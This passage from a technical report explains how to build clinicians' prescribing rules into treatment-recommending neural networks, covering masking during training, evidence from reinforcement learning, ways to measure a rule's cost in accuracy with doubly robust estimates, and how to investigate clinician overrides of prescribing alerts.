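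The damage could extend to patients the rule doesn't cover. A patient with a body mass index of 29 resembles one with 31, so the prediction for the low dose would probably fall for both. Without *M* to offset the fall, the network would recommend the low dose to the patient at 29 for no medical reason. Replacing *M* with infinity is safer when the network is in use but worse during training, because the loss becomes infinite and training fails immediately.

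### Deleting the records or masking only the choice

Sun and Tsiourvas suggest deleting rule-breaking records before training. They show that *M* then never enters the loss. The first part of the loss uses only the recommended treatment, which is never barred, and the second uses only the treatment the patient received, which is always allowed after the deletion.

The alternative is to keep two versions of the scores. The network uses the masked scores to choose a treatment and the original predictions to calculate the loss. With the `apply_rule` function from the previous section, this takes one extra line:

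```python
def loss(x, received, y, mu=0.0001):
    raw = network(x)                     # predictions without the rule
    masked = apply_rule(x, raw)          # used only for the choice
    choice = masked.argmin(dim=1)
    row = torch.arange(len(y))
    outcome = torch.where(choice == received, y, raw[row, choice])
    error = (y - raw[row, received]) ** 2
    return (mu * outcome + (1 - mu) * error).sum()
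```

The table shows what each approach does with the record of the patient who took the low dose.

| Approach | Prediction in the squared error | Loss from this record | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* enters the loss | 1,000.20 | About 1,000,000 | To cancel *M* |
| Delete the record | None | 0 | Nothing |
| Mask only the choice | 0.20 | About 0.04 | The low dose was correct for this patient |

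Deleting the training records that break a rule is simple, and it doesn't bias the predictions for the allowed treatments, provided there is no unmeasured confounding. Whether a record is deleted depends only on the patient's features and treatment, so the patients on each allowed treatment are the same as before. But deletion removes the only evidence on how the barred treatment performed in the patients the rule covers, so the network can only extrapolate its predictions for them. This does no harm while the rule is in force, but if the clinicians later relax the rule, as the FDA did for metformin in 2016, the network will have learned nothing about how the treatment works in the newly eligible patients.

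In the warfarin experiment, deletion would have removed a fair number of records. The simulated doctors gave the low dose to about 33% of patients with an average body mass index and to 9% of those one standard deviation above the average. Sun and Tsiourvas don't report how many records broke their rule.

Masking only the choice keeps the records of patients whose doctors broke the rule, which may be misleading if doctors did so mainly for patients who could tolerate the drug. Because the network uses the same hidden layers for all treatments, these records also influence its predictions for other treatments and for patients outside the rule. The network also uses some of its capacity on predictions that can never lead to a recommendation.

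Masking the choice seems the better default because a developer can still delete individual records that turn out to be errors. It also lets the hospital compare each patient's predicted outcomes under the barred treatment and the allowed one, though only as a rough guide.

### How little the rule changes what P-ReLU learns

With either approach, the rule affects training only through the first part of the loss, by changing which treatment the network recommends. Suppose another patient has the same features but received the high dose, which was wrong. The first part of the loss pushes down the prediction for the medium dose if the rule is present, and for the low dose, which has the lowest score, if it is not. The strength of this push is 0.0001 in both cases. The push from the prediction error for the high dose is 6,000 times as strong, at 2 × 0.9999 × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.6.

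The effect on the final predictions is easy to estimate for a group of identical patients. If a share *q* of them received the recommended treatment, with an average outcome of *ȳ*, the prediction that minimises the loss is:

*ȳ* − μ(1 − *q*) / (2(1 − μ)*q*)

If one in four received the treatment and the average outcome was 0.30, the prediction is 0.29985. If only one in a hundred received it, the prediction is about 0.295. Shifts this small would change the recommendation only when two treatments are almost tied.

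A P-ReLU network trained with the rule should therefore make nearly the same recommendations as one trained on the same records without the rule and then filtered to pick the next-best allowed treatment. This is an inference from the loss function, since Sun and Tsiourvas did not compare the two approaches. Deleting records from only one network's training data could easily change the recommendations more than the rule does.

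A larger μ would give the rule more influence but make the predictions worse. With μ = 0.5, the formula gives the first group a predicted chance of error of −1.2, an impossible value. The better reasons to build the rule into P-ReLU are the guarantee and the decision tree that clinicians can inspect.

### Masking a network that outputs probabilities

A rule can have more influence on the Prescriptive Neural Network of Bertsimas and colleagues, which outputs a probability for each treatment. Its training has two stages. The first produces an estimated outcome for every patient under every treatment, usually with the doubly robust formula. The second trains the network to minimise the average of:

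Σ (probability of treatment *t*) × (estimated outcome under treatment *t*)

Gradient descent can't work on the final choice, just as it can't work on the step function in P-ReLU's rule unit. The network therefore trains on the probabilities, which change smoothly.

A mask would go between the raw scores and the softmax, during training as well as in use:

```python
z = z.masked_fill(blocked, -torch.inf)   # blocked: True where a rule bars t
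probs = torch.softmax(z, dim=1)
loss = (probs * estimates).sum(dim=1).mean()
```

The gradient for each treatment's score is the treatment's probability times the difference between its estimated outcome and the weighted average outcome. Training raises scores whose gradient is negative and lowers those whose gradient is positive. The table continues the injured spleen example, with invented risks of death and a rule that bars observation.

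| | Observation | Blocking the vessel | Removing the spleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Probability without the mask | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.0084 | −0.0078 | −0.0006 |
| Probability with the mask | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0 | −0.00375 | 0.00375 |

Without the mask, training slightly raises the score for removing the spleen, because its risk is below the average of 0.086. With the mask, the average covers only the allowed treatments and falls to 0.065, so training lowers that score. The network now learns to choose between the two treatments the patient can have. The gradient for observation is exactly 0, so this patient's record no longer directly changes the score for observation.

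Records that break the rules don't make the loss explode here, because the estimate for a barred treatment is multiplied by a probability of 0. The mask also removes some of the least reliable estimates. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death under a barred treatment is 0.3, and the patient had a 1% chance of receiving it but did receive it and survived. The doubly robust estimate is 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.01 = −29.7, which would pull the network strongly towards the barred treatment if there were no mask.

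If the rules bar every treatment for a patient, the softmax returns undefined values that can invalidate the whole training step, so the developer has to leave such patients out. Bertsimas and colleagues did not test a mask or a prescribing rule, but they suggest a penalty for recommending too many changes from the treatments patients received. This would limit the total number of changes without ruling out any particular treatment.

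### What reinforcement learning shows about masks

Most of the evidence on training with masks comes from reinforcement learning in games and simulations, where a program can try actions freely. Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods that raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards, remain valid with a mask. For any given situation, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the gradient is correct for the masked program.

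In their example, a program chooses the first of four equally likely actions and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradients for the four scores are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask blocks the third action, they become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33.

Huang and Ontañón also compared masks with penalties in their resource-harvesting game. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 for each invalid action worked as well as the mask, and both scored 40. On the three larger maps, the mask still scored 40, but no penalty they tried scored more than 1. The largest map has 576 squares and usually only two units that the program can select, so the program rarely found a valid action by chance. With a penalty of 1 per invalid action, the program mostly learned to avoid invalid actions but never learned to harvest. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, similarly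 object to penalties because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is permissible, with a noisy reward.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a variant that used the mask to choose actions but calculated the gradients from the unmasked probabilities. It scored about as well or better on most maps, but its behaviour changed much more between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for the ordinary mask. The advice to mask only the choice still holds for P-ReLU, because a P-ReLU score predicts an outcome, which a rule doesn't change. A score in a softmax network only expresses a preference among the available options, so training should use the same options as the choice.

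*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains one way in which training without a mask goes wrong. In its example, a program has to walk along a corridor and then go down a staircase. "Descend" doesn't work in the corridor, so training lowers that action's score there. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the program hasn't reached yet.

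Under certain conditions, the probability of a suppressed action after *T* training steps is provably at most exp(−*K*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of actions and *K* is the total suppression over those steps. With 43 actions and *K* = 5, this limit is about 0.00016. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

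The programs recovered from the suppression, which mainly made training take longer. With the best-performing network design, the final score was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked program finished slightly ahead.

A prescribing model could have a similar problem. If training penalises recommending metformin to patients with an eGFR below 30, the shared weights may also lower its score for a patient with an eGFR of 35. But ordinary records include many patients with healthier kidneys who took metformin, and training on those records would counteract the effect. The risk is greater for a drug that suits only a small group of patients, because few records would raise its score again.

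### Masks based on human judgement

Unlike an invalid move in a game, a barred drug is possible to give, but the clinicians judge it too dangerous. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) come closer to this situation in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, where they used masks to impose rules of thumb on three business problems.

In a car paint shop, the program had to reorder cars to reduce colour changes. Some masks enforced provably optimal steps, such as releasing a car of the current colour whenever one is available. Compared with no mask, the full set of masks roughly halved the number of colour changes with the largest storage area but made almost no difference with the smallest.

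In the second problem, a company could turn off its air conditioning three times a day to keep its electricity use below a limit. Without a mask, the program used up its shutoffs and never succeeded in 100 test runs. When a mask allowed shutoffs only at times of very high forecast demand, the program succeeded in all 100 runs with perfect forecasts and in 34 with the least accurate ones. Masks with low thresholds didn't help.

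The third problem, ordering stock for a warehouse, shows how a mask can do harm. One mask kept orders close to the amount given by a standard formula, and the other kept them at least that high. The formula works best when running out of stock is expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item and delivery times were uncertain, the masks reduced average costs by about 5% and 2%. When the two costs were equal, the masks increased them by 9% and 16%.

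Training with a mask doesn't make up for a poor rule, because the network learns to choose as well as it can among the options the rule allows but can't learn that an excluded option would have been better.

### Why the mask has to stay in place

As Huang and Ontañón's experiment showed, a network trained with a mask doesn't learn the rule. Zabounidis and colleagues found a more extreme case in Craftax, where their masked program's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 once they removed the mask. The network still represented situations where an action was valid much like those where it wasn't.

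Training the network to also predict which actions are valid reduced the problem. When the program used these predictions in place of the true mask, it scored 43.2. Such predictions help a robot that has no reliable way to check which actions are valid. A hospital can usually calculate a prescribing rule from the record, so it should use the rule itself. The learned predictor was about 99% accurate, and an error could let a barred drug through.

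Developers can also leave out the mask by accident during testing. The documentation for Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a widely used software library, warns that developers must use special versions of its evaluation tools because the standard ones don't evaluate masked models properly.

A network's dependence on its mask varies with the training method. If the mask in a P-ReLU network applied only to the choice of treatment, the network still learned its predictions for barred treatments from real records, and removing the rule leaves an ordinary unconstrained network. If the developer deleted the records that broke the rule, those predictions are extrapolations. In a masked softmax network, the score for a barred treatment depends entirely on what the network learned from patients who were allowed that treatment.

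Adding a mask later is safer than removing one. Stappert and colleagues suggest that businesses could apply new masks to a trained program without retraining it. A hospital could do the same when a drug gets a new contraindication, and the rule would hold from the first day. The network's ranking of the remaining treatments might not be ideal until it is retrained, especially if the network plans several treatments in a row.

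### What may not carry over to patient records

In the game experiments, masks helped largely because the program wasted less time trying useless actions. A prescribing model trained on past records doesn't try actions, because doctors have already chosen the treatments. Masks can't save it that time, so developers shouldn't expect the dramatic advantage over penalties that Huang and Ontañón found.

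A model that learns from fixed records also can't test its extrapolations, which tend to be too optimistic, as *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A mask helps with barred treatments, because the records often lack examples of them for the patients a rule covers. In a model that plans ahead, the mask must also apply to future treatments. Suppose the model values a treatment today at its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best treatment at the next visit. If a barred drug has an inflated value of 0.95 at that visit and the best allowed drug has a value of 0.60, ignoring the rule adds 0.855 to today's value instead of the correct 0.54.

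The suppression proof may not apply either, because it assumes that an invalid action is always worse than some valid alternative. That is true of walking into a wall, but not of every drug the rules forbid. Some patients do well on a contraindicated treatment, and the records may include such cases.

The proof that masked gradients are valid covers programs that learn from their own actions, but Bertsimas and colleagues don't need it for their loss. Their estimated outcomes stay fixed during the second stage, so the masked loss is an ordinary differentiable function of the weights.

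Predictions can be just as optimistic for allowed treatments that are rare in the records, and a prescribing rule doesn't correct them. Alif and colleagues point out that a treatment isn't unsafe just because doctors rarely gave it, so the list of barred treatments should contain only those that clinicians have decided to forbid. Rare treatments call for a separate method, such as conservative Q-learning, which is designed to counter overly optimistic predictions.

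## Measuring what a rule costs in accuracy

A rule that bars a treatment will sometimes bar the one that would have worked best, so a developer needs to know how much the rule reduces the model's accuracy. Researchers use "accuracy" for three measurements, and a rule can lower one of them while improving patients' care.

### Three meanings of accuracy

Agreement with past prescriptions is the easiest kind of accuracy to measure because it needs only the records. Jaccard and F1 scores for drug lists measure this agreement. They reward a model for repeating what doctors did, and a very simple method can score well. *PACE-RAG* (2026) compares a language-model system for recommending drugs with a baseline that copies the patient's earlier medication. On one dataset, copying had an F1 score of 80.06 and the full system 80.84. On MIMIC-IV the gap was wider, with copying at 40.57 and the full system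 at 47.22.

Obeying a rule can lower this score while improving care. Suppose the rule against metformin applies to 100 test patients, and doctors gave 20 of them metformin anyway. A model that reproduces every prescription matches the records for all 100 patients, while one that follows the rule can match at most 80. The other 20 count as errors, although the model avoided recommending a contraindicated drug. The review by Thomas and colleagues found that unsuitable prescriptions are common.

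Developers can check for such errors separately. Jiang and colleagues audited their system's drug lists against the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that are often inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. Their system recommended 61% fewer of these drugs than RETAIN, an older neural network. It also recommended 34% more of the drugs that certain patients should receive under another set of criteria, START, such as anticoagulants for some people with an irregular heartbeat. A score for agreement with the records would not show either difference.

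Agreement with a known correct treatment is a better measure, but someone must first establish which treatment was correct, as physicians did for the warfarin data and for Zhang and colleagues' pneumonia study.

The remaining measure is the estimated patient outcome, which is in units that matter to patients. Kallus (2016), in *Recursive Partitioning for Personalization using Observational Data*, defines a model's risk as the average outcome if every patient received the treatment it recommends. For example, Patil, Hoppe and Mintz (2024), in *Applications of 0-1 Neural Networks in Prescription and Prediction*, estimated that their network's treatment choices for high blood pressure after childbirth would lower peak pressure by 5.47 mm Hg compared with existing practice. The accuracy of this figure depends on the estimation method, because nobody observed those patients on the recommended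 treatments.

### Where the loss comes from

If the network's scores stay the same, a rule can change a recommendation only when it bars the network's original choice. Otherwise, that choice scored best of all the treatments, so it also scores best among the allowed ones.

Suppose a developer tests a network on 10,000 patients whose correct treatments are known. A rule fires for 800 of them and changes 120 recommendations. Without the rule, 72 of those 120 recommendations were correct. With it, 42 are. The loss is 30 correct answers, which looks very different depending on the group:

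| Group | Patients | Loss of 30 correct answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| Patients for whom the rule fires | 800 | 3.75 |
| Patients whose recommendation changed | 120 | 25 |

The overall loss is the product of three rates:

firing rate × share of those recommendations that change × loss per changed recommendation

Here that is 0.08 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A rule for a rare condition rarely fires, so it will lower overall accuracy only slightly even if it is a bad rule for the people it covers.

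The net loss of 30 also understates how many patients the rule affected. If each patient has only one correct treatment, the rule forces a wrong recommendation for all 72 patients whose correct treatment is barred. The 42 correct recommendations must therefore be among the other 48 patients, for whom the network would have wrongly recommended the barred treatment. So the rule made the recommendation worse for 72 patients and better for 42, and the remaining 6 got a wrong recommendation either way.

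How to interpret the 72 records depends on what counts as correct. If the correct treatment is the one the doctor prescribed, these are records in which the doctor broke the rule, and the clinicians wanted the model to disagree with those prescriptions. If it is the treatment that physicians later found to work, the rule stops the model from recommending effective treatments, and the clinicians should know that.

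A rule can also raise accuracy. Because it only removes options, it can never improve the outcome the network predicts, but it can improve the actual outcome if the network overestimated how well the barred treatment would work. If the figures were reversed, so that the number correct rose from 42 to 72, the same rule would have raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

This breakdown no longer applies if the developer retrains the network with the rule, because the scores can then change for patients the rule doesn't cover. The developer should first compare the same trained network with the rule on and off, then measure the effect of retraining separately.

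### The warfarin experiment

Sun and Tsiourvas give the only direct figures for P-ReLU with and without a prescribing rule. They used 4,416 patients with known stable doses and sorted the doses into low (21 mg a week or less), medium, and high (49 mg a week or more).

For the simulated prescriptions, they used a method from Kallus. With the doses numbered 0, 1 and 2, the probability of dose *p* was proportional to:

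exp((*p* − 1) × (BMI − average BMI) / standard deviation)

In this simulation, a patient whose body mass index (BMI) is one standard deviation above the average has a 9% chance of receiving the low dose, 24% of the medium and 67% of the high. BMI is the only patient characteristic that affects these simulated prescriptions, so agreement with them would be worthless as a measure of good dosing.

The rule prohibited the low dose for patients with a BMI above 30. Whether the rule makes clinical sense is a separate question. The table shows how often each model chose the correct dose.

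| Model | Correct doses | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on the correct doses | 69.11% | 0.60 |
| Large P-ReLU, no rule | 68.27% | 0.76 |
| Separate linear regression for each dose | 66.68% | 0.67 |
| Small P-ReLU, no rule | 64.48% | Not reported |
| Small P-ReLU with the rule | 64.33% | Not reported |
| Prescriptive tree with one feature per question | 63.57% | 1.23 |

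The top row shows the best result from five standard classifiers trained directly on the correct doses, which indicates what a model could achieve with complete information. The large P-ReLU came within a point of it.

Clinicians can read the small, simplified network as a short tree. The simplification lowered accuracy by 3.79 points, about 25 times the 0.15-point difference between the small networks with and without the rule. Someone who compared the large network only with the small constrained one would see a loss of 3.94 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to the rule.

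The 0.15-point difference shows that a network can contain this rule and still choose the correct dose about as often on average. It doesn't establish that the rule costs 0.15 points, or that it costs anything. Across all 4,416 patients, 0.15 points is fewer than seven people. If the small networks varied between runs as much as the large one, and each figure is an average of ten independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be:

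0.76 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.34 points

That is more than twice the difference, so the rule could plausibly have raised accuracy or lowered it by half a point or more.

Sun and Tsiourvas also trained the two small networks separately, and the trees differ in more than the rule. The tree without the rule uses two genes and whether the patient had a blood clot in the lung. In the tree with the rule, the dose for patients with a BMI of 30 or less depends on a single gene variant. Some of the 0.15 points may therefore come from patients the rule doesn't cover.

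The overall figure also doesn't show how patients with a BMI above 30 fared. If the rule applied to 30% of patients and caused the whole difference, the loss among them would be 0.5 points. If it applied to 5%, the loss would be 3 points. Sun and Tsiourvas don't report how many patients had a BMI above 30 or how many recommendations changed. They also don't report a result for the large network with the rule, which is the version a hospital would want if accuracy mattered more than a readable tree.

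Finally, accuracy counts all wrong doses equally. If a patient needs the high dose and the rule changes the recommendation from low to medium, the new dose is closer to the right one, but the accuracy stays the same.

### Estimating the cost when nobody knows the correct treatment

For most drugs, nobody knows the correct treatment for each patient, so developers have to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. The network's own predictions are unsuitable for this because a rule changes a recommendation only when the network predicted a better outcome for the barred treatment than for its replacement, so every change would appear to make the outcome worse. Bertsimas and colleagues instead make separate estimates for the test patients, and they keep half of each dataset for testing to have enough records for this.

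The usual method is doubly robust estimation, which the first section introduced for training. It takes a predicted outcome and, for patients who received the treatment, adds the prediction error divided by the probability of receiving that treatment. The predictions used to test a network should come from a different model.

The method is "doubly robust" because, assuming no unmeasured confounding, the average is right in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Suppose the true risk under a treatment is 0.30, but the model predicts 0.20 for everyone. One in four patients received the treatment, and the model underestimates their risk by 0.10 on average. Dividing this error by the probability of treatment, 0.25, gives an average correction of 0.40. Since the correction applies to only a quarter of the patients, it adds 0.10 overall, and the estimate is 0.20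 + 0.10 = 0.30, the true risk. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged out to zero, so wrong probabilities would not have biased the estimate.

To measure a rule's effect, the developer needs only the patients whose recommendation changed. For each of them, the effect is the estimate for the new treatment minus the estimate for the barred one. For everyone else the difference is zero, because the recommendation is the same with and without the rule.

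These are often the patients with the least evidence, because if doctors mostly followed the rule, very few of these patients received the barred treatment. The estimated risk under that treatment can then depend heavily on one patient's outcome. Suppose the predicted risk under the barred treatment is 0.30 for all 120 patients in the earlier example, the probability of receiving it is 0.01, and one patient received it. The average estimate over all 120 is 0.88 if that patient had a complication and 0.05 if not.

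Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, measured this problem in simulations with 500 patients, where the true treatment effect was always 1. The table shows the typical error of several methods when about 10% of patients received the treatment and the underlying models had the correct form. Overlap is good when treated and untreated patients are similar, and poor when they differ greatly.

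| Method | Error with good overlap | Error with poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Predictions alone | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Doubly robust, with trimming | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Overlap weighting | 0.16 | 0.20 |

With poor overlap, the doubly robust estimator's error was more than twice the effect it was supposed to measure. The error rose to 4.06 when the outcome model had the wrong form, even though the probability model was still correct, which in theory should have been enough.

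Trimming leaves out patients whose probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1, and overlap weighting gives the most weight to patients who could easily have received either treatment. Yang and colleagues recommend these methods when overlap is poor. They worked well in the simulations partly because the treatment had the same effect on everyone, so leaving patients out didn't change the effect being estimated. For a prescribing rule, trimming may remove the patients the developer wants to know about. The result would describe the barred treatment in people who can often take it, but the rule exists because clinicians believe the others are different.

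Newer estimators can reduce the error when a treatment is rare. In simulations with 200 patients, *Adaptive Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Mean Potential Outcome* (2026) reports a bias of 0.138 for the standard doubly robust formula on the hardest of three treatment policies, and 0.010 for the best new method. No estimator can replace unrecorded outcomes, so *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) sets an explicit minimum probability of treatment. It treats patients below that minimum as unsupported by the data and bases the estimate for them on an assumed mechanism. A developer could use the same cutoff to show how much of a rule's estimated accuracy loss comes from recorded outcomes and how much from extrapolation.

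Even with better overlap, the choice of evaluation model can affect the estimate more than the rule does. Bertsimas and colleagues trained networks to choose between two types of artificial heart valve, aiming to reduce the risk that a patient later needs a pacemaker. For the networks that used clinical notes, the estimated improvement was 8.7% when the evaluation model used only tabular data and 32.2% when it also used the notes. If a rule lowered performance by a fraction of a point, the effect would be too small to notice next to a difference of that size.

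It helps to use more than one method to estimate how much a rule reduces accuracy. If the results disagree, the reduction is unknown. Even if they agree, they could share an error. Unmeasured confounding, for example, could bias them all in the same direction. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating agreement only as a diagnostic check.

### What COAT shows about constraints

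Business applications offer some evidence on how much constraints reduce performance, although their constraints differ from prescribing rules. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the outcome of each possible action, then searches for the best decision tree that satisfies a list of constraints. An airline used it to set prices for seat upgrades.

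The proofs in COAT concern computation time. The values of 20 yes-or-no features can be combined in about a million ways, but if each rule in the tree may use only two features, there are 760 possible rules. With a fixed limit of this kind, the time a computer needs to solve a simplified version of the optimisation problem grows manageably with the amount of data. This explains why simple trees are practical to find, but not how much revenue the airline gives up by using one.

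The airline's trial didn't measure the effect of its constraints either, because Drissi and colleagues didn't test an unconstrained version. The trial ran for 17 weeks in 12 markets, with at most 50 pricing rules per market and limits on how far predicted sales could move from past levels. Under this heavily constrained policy, upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in a weighted combination of similar markets that kept the old prices.

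They also ran into the zero-probability problem. The airline introduced prices it had never charged before, for which the doubly robust formula would divide by zero. They used predictions alone for those prices and retrained the model every week as new sales came in. A hospital can't collect the missing data this way, because it would have to give patients a contraindicated drug.

An earlier paper on the same method, *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation* (Subramanian, Sun and colleagues, 2022), does compare results with and without constraints. It sets prices for strawberries using 97,295 records from a grocery chain and estimates the revenue with a separate model.

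| Constraint | Estimated revenue gain over past prices |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| Predicted demand within 50% of past levels | 61.72% |
| Predicted demand within 25% of past levels | 47.49% |
| One price per store, the same or lower for loyalty-card holders | 65.4% |

The tighter demand limit appears to reduce revenue by 35 points. But the unconstrained policy would have almost doubled demand, and the shops might not have had enough strawberries to sell, so part of the apparent loss may be revenue they could never have earned. Subramanian and colleagues saw the same effect in airline pricing, where an unconstrained policy's projected revenue was too high because it sold more seats than the planes had. The estimated loss from a prescribing rule can likewise be too high if the model's prediction for the barred treatment is unrealistically good.

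These demand limits also differ from a prescribing rule because they apply to a total, so a price change for one group of customers can force a change for another. A rule about metformin affects only the patients who meet its conditions. A hospital would face the same kind of tradeoff as with demand limits if it capped the total number of patients who could receive a scarce drug.

### What to report

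A developer should report how often the rule fires, how many recommendations it changes, and what happens to the patients in the affected group. For the example with 10,000 patients, the report could look like this:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule fires | 800 of 10,000 patients (8%) |
| Recommendation changes | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Correct answers lost and gained | 72 lost, 42 gained |
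| Net loss where the rule fires | 3.75 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.4) |
| Net loss overall | 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.51) |

The intervals use the fact that the developer tested the same patients with and without the rule. Only patients whose answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right add to the uncertainty. For the 800 patients, the standard error of the net loss is:

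√(72 + 42 − 30²/800) ≈ 10.6 patients

The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 10.6, or about 9 to 51 patients, and the developer then divides both ends by 800. This interval accounts only for chance in which patients were in the test. If the developer retrained the network with the rule, they should also report the spread over several training runs.

When the correct treatments are unknown, the developer should use estimated outcomes instead and report how many of the affected patients received the barred treatment. If that number is 0 or 1, the report should state that the records can't show how much the rule reduces accuracy.

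Clinicians can then review the changed recommendations, which is feasible for 120 patients. Records alone may not show which treatment was right. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a test of a language model on British patient records. Patients' medication changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that staff had coded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The codes were therefore almost useless for identifying who needed a change, and an experienced clinician had to assess every case in the study.

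## When the rule and the records disagree

A rule and the records disagree if many past patients received a treatment that the rule bars, or if estimated outcomes get worse when the developer applies the rule. The doctors may have made mistakes, or the rule may be wrong, and these figures alone don't show which is true.

Hospitals know this problem well because their prescribing software already contains rules. When an order breaks one, the software shows an alert, which the clinician can usually override.

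### How often clinicians override rules, and how often reviewers agree

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked samples of patient charts to decide whether the overrides were appropriate. They usually accepted an override if the reason fitted the guidelines, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without problems.

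The answer depends heavily on the type of rule. The table shows results from Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, as Poly and colleagues report them.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode 78 out of 100 kidney alerts, and reviewers would have agreed with about nine of those overrides. A model that imitated these clinicians would learn mostly mistakes about kidney function. But a hard constraint based on the allergy alerts would block many reasonable prescriptions.

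These figures don't transfer well between hospitals. In one hospital's intensive care units, reviewers accepted 87.5% of the overrides of kidney alerts. About half of those alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium. For drug interactions, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that reviewers accepted 68.2% of 496 overrides in primary care, far more than the 12% in the table, although both studies cover 2009 to 2011. The samples and the reviewers' criteria probably explain much of the gap. Many alerts are only cautions, so a high override rate doesn't mean clinicians often ignore contraindications. A hospital has to review its own records for each rule.

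### Finding the cause

The developer should count the treatments patients received, because a clinician's response to an alert can be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians cancelled an order after an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. The study counted the alert as overridden if they did so within 48 hours.

A few rules usually account for most of the conflicts with the records. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The study excluded alerts about drug interactions and allergies, but the same approach makes sense for prescribing rules. The developer picks the rules that the most records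 break, and clinicians read a random sample of the charts behind those records. The table lists the possible causes in a sensible order for checking.

| Cause | What the records show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late data | The rule no longer fires once someone corrects the value or uses the one the doctor had at the time | Fix the data or the code, and keep the rule |
| Prescribing error | The data are right and the chart gives no good reason | Keep the rule |
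| Justified exception | The chart gives a good reason, which rarely recurs in other patients | Keep the rule, and let the clinician depart from the recommendation |
| Rule too broad | The exceptions share a feature that the rule doesn't test | Add the feature to the condition, or shorten the list of barred treatments |
| Outdated rule | Rule-breaking rises after a trial or a new guideline | Check the new evidence, then rewrite or withdraw the rule |
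| Confounding | Patients on the barred treatment did well but were healthier to begin with | Keep the rule, and look for better evidence |

Data problems come first because they can look like any other cause of disagreement. Suppose a doctor prescribes metformin in the morning and the laboratory reports an eGFR of 25 that afternoon. A program that compares only dates will count this as a broken rule, although the doctor couldn't have known the result. The program should compare the time of each result with the time of each prescription.

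A value can also be correct but temporary. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that reviewers accepted 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts. Most of the 85 involved a brief drop or fluctuation in kidney function that took the patient below a drug's threshold. A rule that required two low results would avoid these cases, but it would be slower to fire for a patient whose kidneys were really failing.

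Sometimes a rule relies on the wrong part of the record. One Mayo Clinic alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. The expert panel that Al Wahsh and colleagues consulted traced the overrides to the alert's use of the patient's long-term problem list. A diagnosis such as depression on that list triggered the alert even if the patient was in hospital for something else.

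Prescribing errors may cluster among a few prescribers. In the outpatient kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those alerts. They may be prescribing out of habit, but they may also treat more patients with kidney disease, so reviewers still need to check the charts. If the prescriptions were mistakes, the rule is working as the clinicians intended, and the hospital may want to tell the prescribers about them.

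An exception might be justified for a patient near the end of life, for whom comfort matters more than a drug's long-term harm. The rule doesn't need to cover every such case, because a hard constraint limits only what the model recommends. The clinician can still prescribe something else and record the reason. If the same reason keeps appearing, the rule is probably too broad.

Allergy rules are a common example of rules that are too broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from one US hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug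 before, and for 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

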